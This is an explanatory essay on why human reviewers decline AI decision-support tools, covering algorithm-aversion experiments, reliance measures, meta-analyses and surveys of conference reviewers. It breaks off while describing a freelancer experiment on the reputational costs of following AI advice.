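# Why some reviewers refuse AI assistance, and what uneven use does to the fairness of a panel

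## What it means to refuse AI assistance

Many institutions ask people to judge large numbers of cases, such as grant applications, conference papers, asylum claims, bail hearings and university admissions. A growing number offer those people AI software that summarises a file or proposes a score, and some of them decline to use it. Suppose a research funder divides 200 applications among its reviewers. Adler reads an AI-written summary and a suggested score before reading each application. Brandt has the same software but closes it and goes straight to the application. An applicant whose project is on the border between funding and rejection cannot know which of the two will read the file.

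Adler and Brandt are reviewers, meaning people who assess cases (papers, applications, claims, defendants) and recommend or make a decision. A panel is all the reviewers who share an institution's cases, whether they judge each case jointly or singly. Asylum officers who work alone in separate offices are a panel, just as five professors around a table are. The funder's software is decision support, meaning that it gives a reviewer a score, recommendation, summary or draft and leaves the decision to the reviewer. Judges who consult a risk score before ruling on bail also have decision support, because they can set the software's recommendation aside, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. A reviewer who uses the tool on a case is aided on that case, and one who does not is unaided, so the same person can be aided on one case and unaided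 on the next.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation, which also apply to today's AI. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches a machine on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work alongside the machine, which can lead them to misuse or disuse it.

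Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which are common when a tool looks for something rare. For example, a tool might screen 1,000 grant applications, 10 of which contain plagiarism. Suppose it flags 9 of those 10, but also flags one in ten of the honest applications, or 99. A reviewer who follows up all 108 flags finds 11 false ones for every true one, and will probably stop looking at them. The fault lies with whoever set the tool's threshold without considering how rare plagiarism is.

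For a panel, disuse is better defined neutrally, as leaving a tool unused or ignoring its output for any reason, good or bad. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts it as disuse only when a person fails to rely on an aid that would have helped, which makes disuse a mistake by definition. The funder can see from its records that Brandt closed the window, but whether that was a mistake depends on how good the tool is and how good Brandt is, and the funder may know neither.

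Algorithm aversion is one possible cause of disuse. The term means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice from a person would get. A reviewer can meet the first definition without meeting the second. If Brandt ignores the software and colleagues equally, Brandt may be giving the software too little weight for its accuracy, but no less than a human adviser would get. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people discount nearly everyone's advice, so a person who discounts an algorithm may distrust algorithms or may be too sure of their own judgment. Logg and her colleagues also complain that other researchers cite the best-known experiments on aversion as proof of a general dislike, when those experiments concerned people who had just watched an algorithm make errors.

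Disuse can also have more mundane causes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a book chapter from 2002, lists several, including that operators did not realise they could choose between the automated and the manual method, or misjudged the value of each. If a reviewer did not know that AI assistance was available, not using it is no evidence of their attitude to algorithms.

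Automation complacency is a form of misuse, the opposite of refusal, in which a reviewer accepts a tool's output without enough checking. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to having several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A reviewer with forty applications due on Friday would be in that position. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes accepting wrong AI output as the most frequent kind of error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, so refusal is not the usual failure in the laboratory. It is uncertain how far this applies to professional reviewers, because 20 of the 22 such experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) used lay people or crowd workers.

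### Four behaviours that look alike

The simplest way to refuse is to close the tool's window. The tool then has no influence on Brandt's score, and the only trace is a gap in the software's log. Research on reliance mostly leaves this case out. For example, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the person has consulted the recommendation, and find it hard to say what reliance would mean otherwise.

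Brandt might instead open the tool but give its suggestion little weight. Brandt thinks the application deserves 60 points out of 100, sees a suggested 80, and settles on 62. The tool has had a very small effect, and Brandt will give it just as little weight on the next application, whatever score it suggests.

Overriding case by case is more selective. A reviewer overrides the tool by seeing its recommendation and then deciding differently. Brandt may follow the tool on most files but override it on the few from a small research field where, in Brandt's experience, its scores are too low. A reviewer who does this could be the most attentive user on the panel.

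Reviewers can also comply only formally. If the funder requires every reviewer to open the tool and tick a box, Brandt can do both and score the file exactly as before, which is still disuse. Brandt can also copy the suggested score into the form without further thought, which is complacency. Raees and Papangelis describe a version of this in which a tool is accurate, people accept whatever it recommends, and their results look good although they are "merely complying with the system".

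A funder that counted how often reviewers opened the tool would record discounting, overriding and box-ticking all as use. It also would not learn what reviewers thought of the tool, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. Schoeffer and colleagues note that time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence can lead people to rely on a system they do not trust, or not to use one they do.

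### Following the tool when it is right

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose Brandt now opens the tool for 100 applications, each of which deserves either funding or rejection, and the tool is right about 60 of them. Brandt's decisions in this invented example are as follows.

| | Brandt follows the tool | Brandt departs from the tool | Total |
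|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Tool wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Brandt agrees with the tool in only 60 of 100 cases because it is often wrong. Brandt makes 90 right decisions, 55 by agreeing with the tool and 35 by rejecting its recommendation, while following the tool every time would give 60. A colleague who agreed as often as Brandt, but at random, would make about 52 right decisions. A manager who saw only Brandt's agreement rate might still suspect a prejudice against software. Adler, with the same tool and the same files, agrees with it 95 times, on 58 of its right recommendations and 37 of its wrong ones. Adler therefore catches only 3 of its 40 errors and makes 61 right decisions.

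A reviewer's rate of agreement with an AI tool determines only a range of possible results. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that is right on seven of ten decisions and a reviewer who follows seven of its recommendations. Depending on which three the reviewer overrides, the final decisions are 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent correct.

As the tool improves, a given agreement rate leaves a narrower range for the reviewer's accuracy, so with a very good tool a low agreement rate is informative. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100 and a reviewer follows it 70 times. At most 10 of the 30 overrides can correct an error, so at least 20 replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the reviewer can be right at most 80 times. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for decisions with two options, a reviewer can beat the tool only if their agreement rate is higher than twice the tool's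 accuracy minus 100 percent. That threshold is 40 percent agreement for a tool that is 70 percent accurate, and 80 percent for one that is 90 percent accurate. If a reviewer's agreement rate is below the threshold, we can conclude that the overrides lower accuracy, but not why the reviewer made them.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, filled in such a table with data from 240 participants, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI advice was right in exactly 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, for a total of 30.5 percent. Their decisions were correct in 62 to 67 percent of trials, depending on how much detail the screen showed, so they would have done better to follow every recommendation. They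 also followed the advice in about 61 percent of the trials where it was wrong, which suggests that they had trouble telling good advice from bad, whether or not they were averse to AI.

Mishra and colleagues could fill in the table because three automotive experts had established the right answer for each car. A grant panel has no such answers to check against, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced.

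Guo and colleagues object to the table on other grounds. A reviewer can judge only how likely a recommendation is to be right given the file, so a sensible decision to follow it will sometimes turn out badly. The table also treats all errors alike, so ignoring the tool on a near toss-up counts the same as ignoring it when it was clearly more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the reviewer with an ideal one who has the same information, and measuring how much worse the real reviewer does. They divide this loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong files. A reviewer who is averse to the tool should show reliance loss. This diagnosis is better than the table's, but it needs more data, including the reviewer's own judgment of each case before the tool's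 recommendation appears.

### Override rate, weight of advice and noise

The override rate is how often a reviewer departs from a recommendation after seeing it. It was 30.5 percent in the used-car experiment. The calculation should exclude files on which Brandt never opened the tool, as well as files for which the tool supplied only a summary, because a summary contains no recommendation to override.

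Agreement, the complement of the override rate, can overstate how much a reviewer relies on a tool because it includes cases in which the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. If Brandt and the tool agree on 80 files out of 100 before Brandt sees its output, and Brandt then switches on 5 of the other 20, the agreement fraction is 85 percent and the switch fraction is 25 percent. Guo and colleagues also count reliance only where the person and the tool differ.

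For scores and other numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If Brandt first gives an application 60, sees the tool's 80 and ends on 67, Brandt has moved 7 of the 20 points towards the tool's score, so the weight of advice is 35 percent. The weight is zero if a reviewer ignores the advice and 100 percent if the reviewer adopts it outright. Brandt's 35 percent is quite ordinary, since Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice, although someone advised by a single randomly chosen person should generally move halfway. To show that Brandt is averse to algorithms, an experimenter would have to either present the same 80 as a colleague's score and find that Brandt moved further, or establish that the tool was accurate enough to deserve more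 than 35 percent.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It also needs a first estimate, which is easy to collect in a laboratory. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided, saw the advice and decided again. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that outside the laboratory, people often make no separate decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Adler's screen shows the suggested score from the start, so nobody can calculate Adler's weight of advice.

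Noise is unwanted variation in the judgments that different reviewers, or one reviewer at different times, make of the same case. If Brandt gives an application 60 and another unaided reviewer gives it 74, that is noise, and so is a 68 from Brandt two months later. The funder can estimate noise by having several reviewers score the same files independently and measuring the spread. Panels had noise before they had software, but uneven use of a tool can add a score gap, which is the average difference between the scores that aided and unaided reviewers would give the same case. The gap can be zero while individual scores still vary widely, if the tool's increases and decreases cancel out. If aided reviewers score five points higher on average, however, applicants whose files go to reviewers like Adler start with an advantage unrelated to their projects.

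## How visible errors and self-confidence reduce trust

People who watch an algorithm make mistakes often stop relying on it, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Logg and colleagues say other researchers have misread these experiments.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first experiment, 361 people with an average age in the early twenties played business school admissions officers in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. They used the application data of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, to forecast each student's percentile rank for success among classmates. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. The researchers also told participants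 about a statistical model that forecast the same outcome from the same data.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. A second group saw only their own forecasts and the results, and a third saw only the model's forecasts and the results. The fourth group skipped the practice. Before making ten paid forecasts, all participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine all ten payments. The payment was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

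The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

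Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments with a different task, where online workers (410 in the first, 1,036 in the second) ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. The participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts in the practice rounds, and the model did better for 83 percent of them. They were still among the people least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only participants who had seen the model do better, the effect remained significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The exception was the smaller air passenger experiment.

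The drop was not always large. In the bigger air-passenger experiment, some participants believed that the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would. Among them, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent, still a majority, of those who had watched it make mistakes.

### Why an algorithm's errors count for more

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the results to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a slow detour on a hunch will probably trust the next hunch too, but might switch off a navigation app that suggested the same detour.

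Participants' ratings fit this account. In the first experiment, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. Among participants who had seen both forecasters perform, the ratings were 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, confidence in the model fell after they saw it perform. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of them, where the forecaster was someone other than the participant.

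The researchers also asked how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. The payments show how often they really did.

| | Estimate by people who had seen neither | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since people had greatly overestimated it at first and practice made their estimates more accurate. They also overestimated themselves, and practice did less to correct that. The five-point difference in the second row is too small to be statistically reliable. The table also shows that people who had watched both forecasters still expected the model to be right more often, but most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human anyway.

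Participants may have forgiven people's errors more readily because they expected people to learn from them. They rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and finding underappreciated candidates, though they thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Forgiving the person makes sense if only the person can improve. But in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey objected that the person will often not improve, and will go on making worse mistakes than the algorithm.

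In the 2015 data, participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right. This counts against another explanation, that people prefer human forecasts because they hope for a perfect one and think only a human could make it. Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, partly supports that explanation. It suggests that people like the greater variability of human forecasts and will accept more very bad ones for a better chance of very good ones. A reviewer who hopes to spot the one brilliant but odd application might reason this way even without having seen the tool fail.

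Self-confidence can also make people use a model less, even when their opinion of the model stays the same. In their second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let all 206 participants see both forecasters but varied the rule for payment. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within five. They had about as much confidence in the model as other participants did, but they had more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often. If this applies to panels, we would expect reviewers to be most reluctant to use a tool on the files they find easy, however good the tool is.

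### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues used the weight of advice to measure how much people rely on an algorithm before they have seen it fail. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. They also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs (37 percent against 21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (38 against 26). When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

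These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because Logg's participants received no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People may therefore be willing to trust a new tool at first, then trust it less as they see its mistakes.

The outcome also depends on what people are comparing the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task with 403 new participants, none of whom saw any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own estimate. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. When the funder's software suggests a score, Brandt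 is also choosing between an algorithm and a personal estimate, so experiments in which people prefer an algorithm to an anonymous adviser are weak evidence of what Brandt will choose.

Even people who prefer algorithmic advice may give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34 percent and the person's 24 percent. The best weights would have been 100 percent for the algorithm, which meant dropping their own guess, and 50 percent for the person.

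### What two meta-analyses found

In 2025, two research teams published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Both teams report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary. In Logg's photograph experiment, the averages were 45 and 30 percent and the standard deviation was about 36 points, so d was 15 ÷ 36, or 0.42. Here, d is positive when people favoured the AI and negative when they favoured the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen person judging a human will be more favourable than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 64 percent of the time. For a d of −0.21 the figure is 56 percent, and with no preference it would be 50.

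Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when two conditions hold: the AI seems more capable than a human, and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Where both held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27), and elsewhere they preferred humans (d = −0.50). The following averages exclude eight outlying results.

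| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems highly capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to the upper right cell, people resist even an AI that seems highly capable if they think the case calls for individual attention. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. The same panel might therefore welcome a plagiarism checker but refuse a suggested score for an asylum claim.

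Results vary widely around these averages. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of new studies in the most favourable cell would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each task and how much the task needed personal treatment, so the cells reflect the coders' perceptions, which may differ from those of the original participants. The choice of categories still mattered. When the researchers sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, the categories did not significantly predict a preference for AI.

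*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, participants showed a fairly small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was strongest towards robots and other AI with a body, and stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It has weakened over time, particularly in judgments of how competent AI is, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

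This trend affects how we read the other meta-analysis, by Qin and colleagues, because its newest articles date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Tasks that seemed beyond AI then may not seem so now, which would move them from the bottom row of the table to the top. If the framework is right, that should reduce aversion in impersonal tasks but do little where people want individual attention.

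Qin and colleagues also found that the preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. One likely reason is that people can praise an algorithm on a questionnaire without giving up a judgment of their own, as they would by using it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed their intuition even when they recognised that another answer was more likely to be correct. Reviewers surveyed by a funder about a new tool may therefore express more enthusiasm than their later use of it would suggest.

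### How distrust sustains itself

A reviewer who has lost trust in a tool could regain it by seeing the tool do well. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why this may not happen. A person supervises a machine through a long series of cases without knowing whether it is a better or worse judge than they are. In each case the person forms a view, sees the machine's recommendation and decides whether to act, as when a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Only acting reveals who was right. If the doctor orders no biopsy, nobody learns whether the machine's advice was correct, and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same. The researchers call this verification bias.

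Suppose a reviewer, Brandt, can confirm whether an application contains plagiarism only by investigating it. Ten in every 100 applications do. Brandt judges 80 percent of plagiarised applications correctly, and the same share of honest ones. The tool could be good, judging 90 percent of applications correctly, or poor, judging 70 percent correctly. In this example, it is good.

While Brandt trusts the tool, Brandt investigates every application it flags, which means 9 of the 10 plagiarised applications and 9 of the 90 honest ones. Brandt uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to revise the odds that the tool is good. A correct flag multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, because a good tool is only slightly more likely than a poor one to catch a real case. A false alarm multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, because a good tool is much less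 likely to raise one. Nine of each would reduce the odds to about 1/2,000 of their starting value, so Brandt will stop trusting the tool well before the hundredth application. The 81 honest applications that the tool correctly cleared would have far outweighed the false alarms, but Brandt never investigated them and so does not count them in the tool's favour.

Brandt now investigates only Brandt's own suspicions. In the next 100 applications, Brandt suspects 26, of which 8 are plagiarised and 18 are honest. The tool correctly judges 90 percent of these 26, including most of the honest ones, and this time Brandt can see that it was right. The odds that the tool is good rise about twentyfold for every 100 applications. Brandt eventually trusts the tool again and investigates the applications it flags, but then finds false alarms and loses trust again.

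de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if the machine is better than the person and cases that call for action are rare enough. The person "hesitates forever", in the words of their abstract, and goes on overruling a superior machine at intervals. The opposite mistake is possible when most cases call for action. Even a poor machine's flags then usually prove right, and its misses go unseen, so the person may become permanently convinced that it is the better judge.

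In this example, Brandt has no prejudice against software and updates correctly on everything the investigations reveal. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, the business school ESMT Berlin's own account of the research, says that the setting in which people work can stop them from learning whether a machine is better, even if they have no inherent mistrust of it. When de Véricourt and Gurkan added such mistrust to the model, as a fixed extra weight on the person's own judgment, they found the same failures to learn as long as the weight stayed within certain limits.

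Reviewers who close the tool's window have less chance of regaining trust in it than anyone in the model. The distrustful Brandt in the example regains some trust because Brandt still sees each recommendation and can compare it with what the investigation finds. Reviewers who have closed the window cannot make that comparison, so one bad week with the tool could make them distrust it permanently. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Massey similarly observed that drivers who ignore a navigation app's suggested route do not find out how long it would have taken.

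The model is mathematical and does not rest on an experiment, so it is unclear whether real reviewers behave like this. But its central assumption fits grant review, because a funder can follow up only the projects it supports.

### From students to professional reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from students, online workers and consumers, who differ from professional reviewers in important ways, including skill. In the business school experiments, participants' predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the real outcomes, against 0.53 for the model, so anyone who bet on their own forecasts was making a mistake. An admissions officer with twenty years' experience might do much better than a student in a laboratory, and an officer who could beat the model would be right to rely on personal judgment.

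Professionals seem to rely on advice less than lay people do, and some evidence suggests this harms their accuracy. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts at work. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. Lay people relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than on the same advice labeled as coming from a person. The professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the professionals were less accurate than the lay people with algorithmic advice because they used it so little.

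The professionals' behaviour looks more like self-confidence than a particular dislike of algorithms. Logg and her colleagues cite a similar result, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise in a subject relied less on an algorithmic forecast and performed worse as a result. These findings agree, but they are not much evidence. The 70 security professionals were volunteers from email lists, 67 of them were men, and as Logg and her colleagues acknowledge, they probably differed from the online workers in more than expertise.

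Grant reviewers also get less feedback than the students in the 2015 experiments, who saw the true answer seconds after each forecast. A reviewer may never learn whether a suggested score of 80 was right, but can easily see other errors, such as a summary that gets the sample size wrong or attributes a method to the wrong applicant. If professionals react to errors as the students did, their trust in a tool will depend mostly on mistakes they can check against the file, which may not reflect the quality of its scores. Reviewers could therefore reject a tool that writes clumsy summaries but gives sound scores, and keep using one with fluent summaries and bad scores.

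The students also had to make a single choice between the model and themselves for all ten forecasts, after about 15 minutes with the model. Reviewers usually decide file by file over months, and can often change a suggested score. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can change its output. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Massey wondered how a long history with a tool would affect people's resistance to it, and said that resistance to a navigation app at home had shrunk as the app's successes added up. Massey also suspected that people are more averse to algorithms when the stakes are high, but had little evidence for this at the time. If so, a judge deciding a bail case may be more reluctant to use an algorithm than a student forecasting for a ten-dollar bonus.

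The meta-analyses are an even less direct guide. Many of the studies that Qin and colleagues pooled measured how job applicants, patients or customers felt about an AI that would judge or serve them. These people may want a human who will notice what is unusual about their case. A reviewer is the one judging, and may or may not feel the same on the applicant's behalf. Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in studies with more realistic conditions, so laboratory figures may exaggerate how much aversion a working panel would show.

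The direction of these effects is therefore more likely than their size to carry over to professional panels. Reviewers will probably trust a tool less after they see it make an error, and those who are surest of their own judgment will probably use it least. Both tendencies would make use uneven across a panel, even among reviewers with the same attitude to AI. If the tool makes no visible mistakes in Adler's first twenty files but three in Brandt's, the two reviewers may treat it quite differently for the rest of the season.

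## Reasons reviewers give for refusing

In July 2026, researchers asked reviewers directly why they turn down AI tools, which experimenters have to infer from behavior. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had recently reviewed 24,661 papers under two rules for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. One rule banned LLMs. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the conference's reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. About half of the reviewers who replied, 649 people, said they had not used an LLM at all, as did 85 of the 160 area chairs.

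Of these non-users, 609 reviewers and 82 area chairs explained their decision in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme. The last column of the table lists what might change each person's mind.

| Reason | Reviewers | Area chairs | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules, or doubt about them | 61.7% | 30.5% | A clear rule that allows use |
| Independent judgment and responsibility | 22.2% | 23.2% | For some, seeing the tool's output only after reaching a view |
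| Distrust of the tool's ability | 21.5% | 23.2% | Better performance |
| No need for it | 12.2% | 30.5% | For some, output that is quicker to check |
| Peer review is inherently human | 11.8% | 22.0% | Nothing |

Each column adds up to about 129 percent because many people gave more than one reason. A few also mentioned the confidentiality of unpublished work, the environmental cost of LLMs, or the worry that widespread use would make reviewers' perspectives less diverse.

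The reasons in the reviewers' column are mostly about obeying the ban. About 567 of the 649 non-users had worked under it, and only about 36 of the 425 reviewers who reported having the permissive rule didn't use an LLM. Even so, at least 150 reviewers under the ban explained their non-use without mentioning the rules. Reviewers also had some say in which rule they got. ICML had asked 16,824 of them in advance which they preferred, and 16 percent wanted the ban, 34 percent wanted limited use and half would accept either. A reviewer who asked for the ban and later cited policy probably had some other reason for asking.

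Area chairs are better evidence of what people do when they can choose, because ICML gave them no specific guidance on LLMs. Slightly more than half still did not use them. They cited policy reasons, including uncertainty about whether LLMs were allowed, half as often as reviewers did. They were about twice as likely as reviewers to say that they did not need an LLM or that the work belongs to humans. These figures are based on only 82 answers, so one person shifts them by more than a percentage point.

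About 7 percent of ICML's reviewers volunteered for the survey, and 41 percent of those had won the conference's top award for reviewing, which went to 25 percent of reviewers overall. The survey also excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking its rules on LLMs. Conscientious people are therefore probably overrepresented, and they may care more than most about following rules and reading every paper themselves. Reviewers on another panel could give the same reasons in very different proportions.

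### Which reasons are algorithm aversion

Avoiding LLMs because of a ban doesn't show how much weight someone would give an LLM's advice. This disuse comes from the rules rather than from aversion, so the remedy is a rule that allows use or, for the area chairs, one that specifies what is allowed.

People who saw no need for an LLM said they had the expertise already, or a routine that worked. One area chair thought checking the output would take about as long as doing the work unaided. If so, declining is sensible however accurate the tool is on average. A tool that linked each statement to a page of the paper might shorten the checking enough to be worth using.

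Of the reasons reviewers give, distrust looks most like aversion. Reviewers called LLM critiques generic, shallow and prone to hallucination, meaning confident statements with no basis in the paper. Their distrust is justified if that description is correct, but it is aversion if they underestimate the tool, perhaps because they remember an older model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the LLMs were, so we cannot tell which it was. Even if the tool performed better, reviewers would not change their minds unless they saw the improvement.

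To tell whether a reviewer who wants to judge independently objects to algorithms in particular, we would need to know how that reviewer treats human advice. Suppose Brandt, the reviewer who closes the tool's window, refuses to see a suggested score before reading an application. If Brandt also refuses to see a colleague's score first, the objection has little to do with algorithms. Brandt might be content to open the tool after reading the application and settling on a score.

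Some reviewers resist AI suggestions even after submitting their reviews. For its 2025 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used an official tool that emailed reviewers optional suggestions on their submitted reviews. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed the recipients for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

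Reviewers who consider peer review inherently human reject an LLM however capable it is. Some of them may still be averse to algorithms. For example, a reviewer might reject an LLM's critique but accept the same critique from a research assistant. A reviewer who thinks it is also wrong to hand the judgment to a research assistant is objecting to delegation itself.

Aversion could therefore explain some of the distrust and some of the objections on principle, but it describes the other reasons poorly. A funder that bought a better model in response to all this non-use would mainly address the concerns of reviewers who distrust the current one.

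### Different working styles, different help

A person may refuse one kind of AI assistance and want another. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 volunteers from among the 540 people they had emailed, all of whom had served as area chairs for ICLR. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

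Fourteen of these chairs drew on their seniority and networks, tended to read the papers themselves, and argued for ideas they found promising. Others thought a chair should act like a judge, hearing all sides and looking for consensus, and were reluctant to read the papers or add an opinion. Some chairs spent about 10 minutes on a paper, while others spent from 45 minutes to several hours.

The researchers showed each chair sketches of four tools:

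- colour-coded labels for the arguments in each review
- a score for each review's clarity, consistency and tone
- a summary of where the reviewers agreed and disagreed
- links from each comment to the relevant passage of the paper and the authors' reply

Most chairs liked the labels, which organised the reviews much as they already did by hand and left the decision to them. Twelve found the summary useful, twelve valued the links and eight were enthusiastic about the scores. Several said the links would have to work with the PDF reader or printed copy they already used. Seven wanted software to chase late reviewers, a task many chairs found the most frustrating part of the work.

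Arous and colleagues conclude that AI support should fit a chair's way of working. They base this on chairs' descriptions of their routines, and do not report which tools the hands-on and hands-off chairs each preferred. The conclusion is still plausible. A chair who decides from the reviews alone would gain a lot from a faithful summary but might not notice a bad one, whereas a chair who reads the paper anyway needs the summary less and is more likely to catch its mistakes.

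Six of the 27 worried that a summary might contain invented content. By 2026, many area chairs had evidently come to accept this kind of help. In the ICML survey, 75 of the 160 area chairs were using LLMs, and nearly half of those who described their use said it included drawing together the reviewers' opinions.

### Reputation

Kim and colleagues do not list fear of looking bad among the reasons reviewers give. Conference reviewers may have little to fear because they can consult a chatbot in private, but people may also be reluctant to admit to this motive. An experiment can test for the motive without asking reviewers about it.

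Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to each sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category for each image and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their first answer or switch. A human resources specialist would score the workers afterwards, and 30 percent of them would get a second job at double the pay. A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

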